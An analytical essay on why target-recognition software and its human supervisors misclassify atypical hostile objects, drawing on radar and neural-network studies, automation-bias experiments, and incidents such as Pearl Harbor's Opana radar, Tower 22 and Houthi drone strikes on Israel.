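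*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports tests of a later version of the system on vehicles outside its library. The software held 72 templates for each of ten military vehicles, one for every five degrees around the vehicle, and could answer "unknown" if nothing matched well enough. The researchers tested it on two vehicles that were not in the library, an M35 truck and a light vehicle, the HMMWV (Humvee). The table gives the results for the 244 Humvee images at three levels of image detail.

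| Smallest visible detail | Unknown (correct) | M113 personnel carrier | BMP-2 fighting vehicle | Other known vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | 187 | 37 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 metres | 61 | 115 | 29 | 39 |
| 1.0 metre | 22 | 145 | 48 | 29 |

As the images became coarser, the number of wrong labels rose from 57 to 222, but 63% to 65% of them were M113 at every level of detail. The software did much better with the M35 truck. At the middle level, it correctly rejected 242 of 255 truck images but only a quarter of the Humvee images. Someone who tested only the truck would have concluded that the "unknown" option worked well.

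Variants of a listed vehicle caused a different problem. The library's T-72 tank had side skirts and no fuel drums. At the finest level of detail, the software labeled 39 of 255 images of a T-72 with fuel drums on the back as "unknown", but only 4 of 251 images of a T-72 without skirts. At the coarsest level, it labeled about 40% of the images of the tank with drums as American vehicles. These errors were much more scattered than the Humvee's, and no single wrong label accounted for more than about a quarter of them.

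Haspert, Heagy and Sullivan (2007), in *Template-Based Target Identification and Confusion Matrices*, explain where such tables of errors come from. The software scores an object against each template and gives it the label with the highest score. Noise makes the scores vary, so the chance of each label is the chance that its score comes out highest. Similar vehicles have similar templates and nearly equal scores, and a little noise can reverse their order. A cleaner signal should therefore reduce confusion between vehicles in the library. For a vehicle outside the library, the highest score still belongs to a listed vehicle, and a cleaner signal may only make the software choose the same wrong one more consistently. Finer images helped with the Humvee because they contained new detail and the software could answer "unknown".

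Errors also cluster in ordinary camera images. Arandjelović (2015), in *Automatic Vehicle Tracking and Recognition from Aerial Image Sequences*, tested a matching method on three cars, two vans and a tent filmed from an unmanned aircraft. Of the 30 possible ways to mistake one object for another, only eight occurred. The method never confused the tent with anything, but it mistook one car for another in 4.7% of cases and made the reverse mistake in 6.7%. It also sometimes confused a dark van with a dark car of similar shape. The two differed in size, but the method could not use size because the distance to the camera was unknown. With only six objects, the test gives little indication of how often such errors would happen in the field.

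### Neural networks on unfamiliar views and backgrounds

Neural networks, which learn their own cues, have largely replaced hand-built templates in research on radar images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks often repeat the mistake of designers who choose the wrong cues. Networks score close to the maximum on the older public test sets but do worse when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes. One reason the paper gives is that a network can rely on correlations that hold in one set of images but not in others.

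The largest public test of this covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, which a radar on a drone imaged in five kinds of terrain. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports results for ten recognition methods. When training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best method identified 96.4% of the vehicles correctly. When the methods were trained on images from open ground (sandstone and bare soil) and tested on vehicles in a city, a factory site and woodland, they scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. A change of angle was nearly as damaging. After training on images taken with the radar looking down at 15 degrees, the best method scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. Changing the radar's frequency band did much less harm, with the best method still scoring 89%.

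The 96.4% score probably overstates how well the network recognises vehicles. The benchmark splits its images at random, and Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. A network can then score well by remembering training images that are almost the same as the test images.

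In a preprint, Shaya tested how much networks use the vehicle to identify it. He blanked out a square covering each vehicle before both training and testing, so the network saw only the surroundings. On MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s with ten types of military vehicle, the network still identified 73.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer benchmark it identified 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Researchers have known about the problem in MSTAR for about two decades, and the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists it as one of the collection's major flaws. The newer result shows that collecting images in several places did not remove it.

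In terms of the similarity rule, the network gave a large weight to the wrong cue, the vehicle's surroundings, because they predicted the right label throughout training. In new terrain, this cue lowered the network's accuracy. It scored 22.8% there on whole images and 30.8% when Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicle's square alone. From the surroundings alone, it scored 75.6% in the training terrain and 6.9% in the new terrain.

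The background explains only part of the failure. A network given only the square around the vehicle still scored 94.7% in familiar terrain and 30.8% in new terrain. Some of this remaining drop may come from the background, since the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45, which left roughly two-thirds of the square as ground. But buildings and trees also block or distort the radar's view of the vehicle, and better weights cannot restore a cue that is missing from the image.

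More training on radar images did not help either. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network that had already learned general features from about 180,000 radar images. It did about as well on whole images as a network first trained on photographs, but scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was blanked out, so it had apparently learned more about terrain. SARATR-X scored lower than the other network in new terrain but higher in the benchmark's own tests, so the ranking probably depends on how each team trained the networks.

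Shaya also varied the angles in the training set while keeping the number of images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle that mattered most. This behaviour resembles an exemplar theory, in which performance on a new object depends on how close the nearest remembered examples are, but the experiment does not show that a network stores examples as Nosofsky's model does.

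All these tests used parked vehicles and one kind of sensor. Systems in the field can combine several sensors with other intelligence and may do better. But they also face people trying to deceive them, and none of these tests included deception.

### When the right class is not on the list

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier has to put every object into one of the classes it learned. The similarity rule has the same limitation because it compares the classes only with each other. If a new kind of drone matches "returning drone" on one cue in five and "attack drone" on none, its distances from them are 0.8 and 1.0 with equal weights. It resembles neither, but the rule still has a 73% chance of answering "harmless", or 96% with the 9:1 bias. Most neural networks end with a similar step that divides each class's score by the total for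 all classes, so a high figure may mean only that the other classes fitted even worse.

Shaya tested a milder version of the problem, in which the training images include a vehicle but not from the angle being tested. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at two angles, and the other ten had images only at the first. When tested at the second angle, 45 degrees from the first, the network identified those ten types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at that angle. Adding second-angle images for most types made the network less accurate on the types that still lacked them.

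The network labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30 complete types. Random guessing among all 40 would have given 75%. Shaya suggests that the angle itself had become a cue, since every training image from that angle showed one of the 30. At the same angle, the network identified those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user would have had reason to trust it there. With a gap of only 15 degrees, the effect nearly disappeared.

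Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but he reports only the labels the network assigned, not their scores. The network also had no "unknown" option, so it had to label every image. The experiment shows which wrong labels it tends to assign, and a version that could reject images might have avoided some of these errors.

Software with such an option usually adds a limit on distance. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that identifies drones from their radio signals. It stores the average signal features of each known type and how much they vary, much as in a prototype theory. The system assigns a new signal to the nearest type if it lies within a cut-off, and otherwise labels it unknown. The cut-off is the average distance of that type's own members plus three standard deviations. This can catch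 the drone that resembles neither class. It is less likely to catch the disguised attacker, which falls inside the cut-off for a returning drone unless the comparison gives the radio signal a lot of weight.

### Telling the causes apart

An operator or the software may call a hostile drone harmless because of bad weights, a missing class, or a sensible judgment about what is common and how serious each mistake would be. The wrong label looks the same in each case, but the causes respond to different changes, so a test can tell them apart.

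One test is to show the operator equal numbers of hostile and harmless drones and tell them the numbers are equal, which should remove the bias. An operator with equal weights will still call the disguised attacker hostile only 5% of the time, while one who favours the radio signal will do so 73% of the time. If performance improves that much, the bias was causing most of the errors, but if it barely changes, the weights are the more likely cause. The next step would then be to check whether drawing attention to the radio signal changes the answer.

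Neither change helps when a class is missing. The drone that matched "returning drone" on one cue and "attack drone" on none is at least as close to "returning drone" under any set of weights. Unless the operator is biased towards "hostile", the chance of a "hostile" answer therefore never exceeds 50%. The operator needs another class or permission to answer "neither". Shaya's experiments similarly separate badly weighted cues from gaps in the library, but in software. Blanking out the vehicle reveals a badly weighted cue, and removing some vehicles' images at one angle shows the effect of a gap.

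Judgments about base rates and costs are the hardest to call mistakes. Suppose the base has records of 100 earlier drones with exactly these cues, of which 77 were its own drones with faulty radios and 23 were attackers. An operator who knows this and always answers "harmless" will be right 77% of the time, which is the best anyone can do with those five cues, but will let through every attacker that shows them. The errors all fall on the same rarer kind of drone, even though the cues are weighted well and the list of classes includes attackers.

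Whether "harmless" is still the right answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. With those records, treating the drone as hostile is better on average if letting an attacker through is more than about 3.3 times as bad as shooting down one of the base's own drones. It surely is when an unmanned drone is heading towards sleeping soldiers. If an aircraft may be carrying passengers, a false alarm could be the worse mistake, and with the same odds it would then be better to hold fire. An operator can therefore judge the probabilities correctly and still apply a threshold that suits a different situation.

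The causes also combine. In the drone example, bad weights alone lower the chance of "hostile" from 73% to 5%, and the bias alone lowers it to 23%, but together they lower it to 0.5%. After a real accident, an investigator has only one wrong label and cannot rerun the encounter with other weights or base rates. The investigator can still check whether the distinguishing cue was on the screen, whether the system had a class for the object, and how often the crew had seen the same pattern turn out to be harmless.

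## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

A supervisor and recognition software may fail on the same unusual object because both compare it with familiar ones. The more often this happens, the fewer of the software's mistakes the supervisor catches.

Suppose 1,000 hostile vehicles pass a camera. The software misses 100 of them, and so does a supervisor who studies the same images without seeing the software's labels. If their errors are independent, both will miss only about 10 of the same vehicles, or 1% of the total.

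Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 vehicles are atypical, like the pickup with a gun under its tarpaulin. Each judge misses 80 of these and 20 of the 900 typical vehicles, so each still misses 100 in all. If errors are independent within each type, we can multiply the judges' miss rates for that type.

| Type of vehicle | Number | Each judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 |
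| Typical | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 900 × 0.022 × 0.022 = 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 64.4 (6.4%) |

About 6.4% of the hostile vehicles now get past both the software and the supervisor, who catches only about 36 of the software's 100 misses. Testing the software and the supervisor separately would not reveal the problem, because each misses 10% of the hostile vehicles in both cases. The same calculation works for false alarms if we count the harmless vehicles that both classify as hostile.

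The errors in this example are correlated only because the same vehicles are hard for both the software and the supervisor to identify. But supervisors usually see the software's label before they answer, and a wrong label can change their minds. In the first case, the errors were independent and the supervisor would have caught 90 of the software's misses. If seeing the label makes the supervisor abandon 60% of those correct answers, another 54 vehicles are missed, for a total of 64.

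That is nearly equal to the total in the second case, so we can't tell the cause of shared misses from their number alone. Hiding the label until the supervisor has answered would prevent the 54 extra misses but would not help with the 64 atypical vehicles. If both causes operate together, the supervisor fails to catch about 86 of the software's 100 misses.

Most experiments on automated advice measure how the label influences people. People can follow a wrong label, fail to look because the machine has marked nothing, or reject a label that is correct. We may not learn much about one of these errors by studying another.

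### Following a wrong label

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants compared the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail with a set of descriptions. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

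Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation, and slightly more often when the round was harder. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a change after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate it.

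About half the recommendations were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Many participants had little reason to keep their first answer. In the five practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 right, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the images were clear and there was no time limit. Someone who cannot do the task does no worse on average by accepting advice, so these results may not apply to trained operators.

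In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could still check the answer against the guide.

When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The paper's lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

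Even the higher figures probably understate how often a wrong label overturns a correct answer. The totals in the paper are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the algorithm recommended it and had nothing to change. If participants' first answers were right as often as in practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public), the wrong label overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. These estimates are rough because practice was easier than the test.

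The rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the algorithm matter most for shared error. The study does not count these rounds as automation bias, because the person did not switch answers. The rate of automation bias can therefore be low even when the rate of shared mistakes is high.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less susceptible, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy and took part in 2025, while the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that the three-year gap should not matter because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That seems reasonable for the task, but less so for people's willingness to believe an algorithm.

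The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality. It might be one in a real unit, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to an assurance they could not check.

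Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more switching in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in a row, each for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory and then online.

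| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed with a correct answer, it was wrong, so a participant who gave in every time would have scored about 28% in the laboratory and 35% online. The online group's score was fairly close to that 35%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

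Participants rated the robot's ability at this task above their own, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9, even though it had told them it could make mistakes. People who reversed their answer had also been less sure of it initially. In the laboratory, their confidence had averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model how armed forces identify targets. The largest difference is probably that participants could not look at the evidence again, whereas an operator who can zoom in on a truck does not have to rely on either memory or the machine.

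The robot's agreement may matter more for shared error. When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time, and their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments. The agreement was random, so it gave them no information. If an operator mistakes an armed pickup for a farmer's and the software does too, the matching label may likewise make the operator more confident in the mistake.

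### Two kinds of automation bias

Whether it is a mistake to follow a wrong label depends on what else the operator knew. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into two kinds on this basis. In weak automation bias, a person acts on the machine's output, or the absence of one, without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has taken in that evidence and follows the machine anyway. In both kinds, the evidence must be accessible, meaning someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. Under their definition, an operator whose workload makes checking impossible is not biased.

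Suppose the software labels our pickup "civilian". One operator accepts the label without enlarging the image, which is weak bias. Another enlarges it, sees what looks like a gun barrel under the tarpaulin and accepts the label anyway, which is strong bias. A third studies the tarpaulin, thinks it covers farm tools and agrees with the label. Neither term fits this third operator well, because they checked the image and saw no contradiction. They matched the truck to the wrong template and would have made the same mistake without the software. A record of labels and decisions would look the same for all three.

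The philosophers regard weak bias as a form of negligence. Their evidence includes a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated computer system. In simpler cases, wrong advice from the system increased errors of commission (acting on a wrong prompt) by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

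Strong bias is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment, which improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38, about 7% of all estimates, as strong bias.

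One objection is that these experts may have had good reasons to defer, because they were unsure of their own estimate and had good experience with the software. People who follow a usually reliable adviser will sometimes repeat its mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure of themselves people feel. Their example is a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular but legitimate income to be creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring software has learned from few such applicants, but accepts its "high risk" label because the software is usually right.

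The loan officer is a good example of the problem with atypical targets, because the software's general record is a poor guide to an unusual case and the officer knows why. The reply is weaker for the pathologists. A split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance, so deferring may have been about as accurate as not deferring. Showing that they trusted the software too much would require comparing their reliance with the software's accuracy on that kind of image, not just counting the bad outcomes.

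A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues comes closer to showing strong bias. Participants judged from a stranger's record whether that person would cooperate in a money game, and some then received advice to cooperate. Among those who had judged the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect. These people acted against evidence they had already assessed, but a money game with strangers is very different from identifying targets.

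### When the software marks nothing

An error of omission occurs when someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. These errors may matter most when software misses a hostile object, because the supervisor then has no box on the screen to question. The West Point study could not measure them because participants in the rounds without a recommendation moved on with no chance to reconsider. In the prescribing experiment, errors of omission rose by 33.3% in the simpler cases when the advice was wrong.

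Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, tested a task much closer to military surveillance. They asked 120 observers to find people holding weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene had 20 people, at most three of them armed. Everyone did two 20-minute sessions, some with and some without a neural network that put coloured boxes around people and marked the likely armed ones in red. An eye tracker recorded where each observer looked.

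The researchers used an eye tracker to separate two kinds of miss. In a search error, the observer never looked directly at the armed person. In a recognition error, the observer looked but took the person for unarmed. If the absence of a red box made observers stop searching, search errors should have been more common with the network than without it. Deza and colleagues found no significant change. But red boxes may have helped observers look at the armed people the network detected and discouraged them from looking at those it missed, and these effects could offset each other in the average.

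Recognition errors are closer to what we would expect from a bad template match. The network's help did not reduce them among the better observers. It may have reduced them among the weaker observers, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). False alarms fell in both groups, so the network seems to have been more useful for clearing unarmed people than for finding armed ones.

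Even with the network's help, the weaker observers did no better than the network alone. This is partly because the researchers defined the weaker observers as those who had found fewer targets than the network. Still, adding such a supervisor would apparently not have improved on the software. The measures do not show whether the observer and the network missed the same armed people, which we would need to know to estimate their shared error.

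*Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) reports a simpler experiment on how people respond to missing boxes. Online workers counted sea creatures in aquarium photographs, with about 36 people in each condition. The researchers drew the boxes themselves, so they could control every mistake.

| Boxes on the photograph | Average counting error | Average time per photograph |
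|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 seconds |
| All correct | 1.5 | 17.0 seconds |
| Half the correct boxes removed | 2.2 | 17.9 seconds |
| As many false boxes as correct ones | 2.5 | 21.9 seconds |

False boxes made people spend significantly longer on a photograph, but missing boxes did not. Viewers can inspect a false box and reject it, but they have no sign that a box is missing. People with half the boxes counted more accurately than people with none, so they did not simply count boxes, but they did not search longer to make up for the missing ones. A military operator might well search harder, because online workers have an incentive to finish quickly and miscounting fish does no harm.

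A supervisor of target-recognition software faces a harder version of this problem. In the fish task, half the boxes were missing, so anyone who looked at a few fish could notice. If software marks 98% of typical vehicles and 20% of atypical ones, the screen will nearly always look complete. Krishna and colleagues also found that image-labelling workers did much worse when they had to respond to the absence of an object than to its presence, so an operator may have trouble noticing a missing box even when checking for missing boxes.

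### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject helpful advice from algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An operator who dismisses a correct "hostile" label misses a real target, and one who dismisses a correct "civilian" label may fire on a harmless vehicle. Supervisors who ignored the software would repeat fewer of its errors, but only because they had stopped using it.

The West Point study reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, much more often than automation bias. These figures are almost certainly too high, because the study counts aversion whenever people kept their answer after correct advice. About half the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had presumably already chosen the correct answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their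 measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer. The study therefore does not show that rejecting good advice is a bigger problem than automation bias.

People may reject automated advice because they expect too much of it. Human-factors researchers use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that machines perform almost perfectly. People who hold this belief can lose trust sharply when they see the machine fail. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid. When the researchers explained why the automated aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

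US Army researchers found it difficult to change operators' trust in a system even by making it less accurate. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) had 22 drone operators work in a flight simulator with a target-identification aid. The aid was 90% accurate for one group and 70% accurate for the other, and its errors were false alarms. The researchers wanted a clear difference in trust to use in later experiments, but did not get one. The difference was larger and in the expected direction among the most tired operators, but splitting 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue left only about four in each group. The sample was too small to show that accuracy has no effect on trust, and the larger studies that Wilson and colleagues review generally find an effect.

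An operator's trust in the software may depend more on which errors the operator notices than on how many the software makes. Wilson and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Madhavan and Wiegmann, who suggested that trust falls when a machine fails on a target that the operator finds easy. If so, an operator who sees the software miss an obvious tank will trust it less. But when the software misses a disguised pickup that the operator also takes for a farmer's truck, the operator doesn't notice the error and may count the case as a success. Operators would then trust the software too much on the objects that both get wrong.

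Long periods without visible errors could make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Recognition software that processes mostly typical objects would resemble the always-accurate system. This is an inference, because the review did not examine typicality.

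### Advice that is wrong at random

None of these target and detection experiments was designed to vary how typical an object was of its class. They made the task harder in other ways, and in most of them the researchers chose when the machine would be wrong.

| Experiment | What made the task hard | When the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Less time, hidden parts of the aircraft | In rounds chosen at random |
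| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory for symbols shown briefly | At random, whatever the image |
| Deza and colleagues | Small figures in cluttered scenes | Wherever the neural network failed |
| Wilson and colleagues | A simulated drone mission | At a rate the researchers set |
| de Witte and colleagues | Many creatures in one photograph | Where the researchers removed or added boxes |

Random errors are a sensible choice for measuring the influence of advice. If the advice were wrong only on difficult images, the researchers could not tell whether the advice or the difficulty had caused a participant's mistake. But real software is wrong more often on unfamiliar objects, which a supervisor may also find hard, and random errors remove this correlation. An experiment in which the machine fails equally often on every kind of object will therefore probably overestimate how many of its mistakes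 a person would catch in the field.

The step from automation bias to errors caused by shared templates is therefore an inference, though part of it has reasonable support. In both drone experiments, people reversed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them. An object that fits no template well should leave an operator unsure, so the machine's label would influence the operator's judgment of that object more than of an ordinary one.

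Operators may miss a disguised object for a different reason. The hostile drone in the similarity example matched "our returning drone" on four of five cues, so the operator would probably be fairly confident that it was harmless. If the software also classified it as harmless, the operator would have no disagreement to resolve and could miss the drone without any automation bias. Teaching the operator to be more sceptical of software would not prevent this unless the operator also examined the drone differently. The experiments on advice cannot show how often this happens, because they mainly measure what people do when the machine's answer differs from their own.

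An experimenter could adapt the aircraft task to test whether people catch the software's mistakes. Participants would classify an enemy aircraft that has the wing taper and wing tip of a friendly one and differs only in its tail. Some would classify it alone, and others after seeing a label from software trained on the same typical examples. The first group's errors would show how often people make the software's mistake unprompted. Any increase in the second group would show how much seeing the label adds to that rate.

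Mammography is a useful comparison because the radiologist and the software read the same image. An operator of a military system may have less data than the software, or different data, which makes it harder to tell why both failed. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, even though they could see the image themselves. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the wrong recommendations. But this is also evidence about the software's influence on people. Measuring shared error would require the radiologists' unaided readings of the mammograms that the software misread on its own.

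## When have hostile objects been taken for harmless ones?

Researchers can count every miss in an experiment because they know which objects were hostile, but armed forces usually learn of a miss only when the object does damage. Investigators then have to work out what the crew thought the object was. An incident counts as a misclassification only if the sensors picked up the object and a person or program judged it harmless. Several well-known incidents only partly meet this definition.

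None of these incidents shows recognition software and its supervisor making the same mistake. In at least three, only people could have classified the contact, and in another the military has not revealed who or what classified it. The incidents are therefore evidence about how people handle unclear radar contacts and, for the balloons, about a simple automatic filter.

### Opana, 1941

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected the first wave of Japanese aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The aircraft were more than 130 miles to the north and produced an exceptionally large echo. The privates telephoned the Army's information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler told them not to worry about it. He knew that American B-17 bombers were probably due from California that morning and assumed the echo came from them.

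The expected bombers were on their way, from a only slightly different direction. The two groups differed most in number, with about a dozen bombers and about 180 Japanese aircraft. Accounts differ on how much of this the privates told Tyler. Later inquiries found that he had almost no training for the post. The people who plotted contacts had left at 7 a.m., and nobody on duty could tell him whose aircraft were in the air. Tyler matched the echo to the one flight he expected, and he had no procedure for checking the match.

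### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The next day, Kingston (2024) reported for ABC News that American personnel had probably mistaken the drone for one of their own returning from a surveillance mission. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* gave the same explanation, citing officials who discussed preliminary findings. Within days, other reports said the base had never detected the drone. That seemed plausible, because soldiers who had served there told The Intercept (2024) that bases in the area lacked capable alert systems.

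The Army's inquiry report, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained through a freedom-of-information request, contradicted the second version and did not confirm the first. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team was following a US drone as it finished its flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, approaching from the south, but the team and the base's surveillance camera stayed on the friendly drone. The attack drone struck at 5:35. Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The team thus seems to have been distracted by the friendly drone rather than to have mistaken the attacker for it.

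The crew, however, told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, and described two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. If one of those was the attack drone, someone classified it as harmless, either as a bird or as a distant object; otherwise, nobody classified it. The Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages, and the Post's account of the rest leaves both possibilities open. Any label must have come from a person, because the base's radars did not classify objects as drones.

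The crew also had a reason to expect an attack. About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned that militias were discussing one on social media, and the base's second-in-command had told the team to stay vigilant. The warning made a hostile drone seem more likely but did not identify which contact to suspect.

### Tel Aviv, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a long-range drone hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv and killed one man. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed group, had launched it from Yemen. In its first statement, Israel's military (IDF, 2024) said it was examining why nobody had identified the drone as a threat. Fabian (2024) reported that the air force had followed the drone for about six minutes. A military spokesman denied that anyone had taken it for a friendly drone.

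*IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, by Lappin and Binnie, reports further details that an air force official gave on 22 July. He said that the air force's operators interpret the radar data themselves, ruling out harmless aircraft, birds and clouds, rather than relying on automatic target classification. In this case a person had wrongly classified the drone as no threat. It had come from the west, as most civilian aircraft bound for Israel do, and the official accepted that this may have contributed to the error. But the drone was flying low, unlike an airliner, and the air force had anticipated attacks from that direction.

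The drone also flew much more slowly than an airliner normally does. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* gives its speed as 80 to 100 km/h, but also says it covered 2,600 km in about 16 hours, which is about 160 km/h. The speed may originally have been in knots.

Accounts differ on which harmless class the operator had in mind. According to The Jerusalem Post, the soldier either overlooked the blip or dismissed it as another false one after nine months of them. *Iran Update, July 22, 2024* (Campa, Braverman and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes the failure to the drone's use of civilian flight corridors and to intermittent radar contact.

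Under the template explanation, an operator who took the blip for an airliner had to overlook two cues that did not fit, its altitude and speed. Dismissing it as a false blip meant overlooking much less, because birds and radar noise can also appear low, slow and intermittent. The operator might have caught the first mistake by checking the altitude, but would have needed other evidence to catch the second. Since the military has not published the operator's own account, we can't tell which mistake the operator made, or whether the operator noticed the blip at all.

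A second drone was approaching from the east at the same time, and The Jerusalem Post suggested that the Houthis might have arranged this as a distraction. According to Campa and colleagues, the Israeli military concluded that the Houthis had not coordinated with the Iraqi militia behind the second drone. That drone could still have distracted the operator.

The military responded by doubling the number of radar operators, so that at least two people would watch each area. This should help considerably if the operator overlooked the blip, but less if the operator judged it harmless, because a colleague used to the same false blips might well agree.

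### Yavne and Ramon airport

A later drone from Yemen hit a building near Yavne, south of Tel Aviv, in December 2024. Israel National News reports that the air force had marked the drone as suspicious and had prepared a helicopter and other defences to intercept it. The air force held back because the drone might have been a civilian aircraft and it could not track the drone continuously. Other aircraft that the air force had not classified as hostile were flying nearby.

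The harmless class involved, civilian aircraft, is clearer in the Yavne case than in the others, but the crew did not decide that the drone was civilian. They decided that they were not sure enough to shoot, which is a judgment about the harm each error would do. The sirens stayed silent because nobody had classified the object as hostile, although a needless siren does far less harm than shooting down a civilian aircraft. The air force's commander concluded that warnings should go out even when the classification is unclear.

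Alarms also depended on classification at Ramon airport in southern Israel, where a Houthi drone hit the passenger terminal on 7 September 2025 and lightly injured eight people. Ynet News' *IDF* reports the air force's initial finding that its systems had detected the drone but had not classified it as hostile, so neither the interceptors nor the alarms were activated. Investigators found no sign of a technical fault, but did not say what harmless class the drone had resembled, which cues differed, or whether a person or software had assigned the label.

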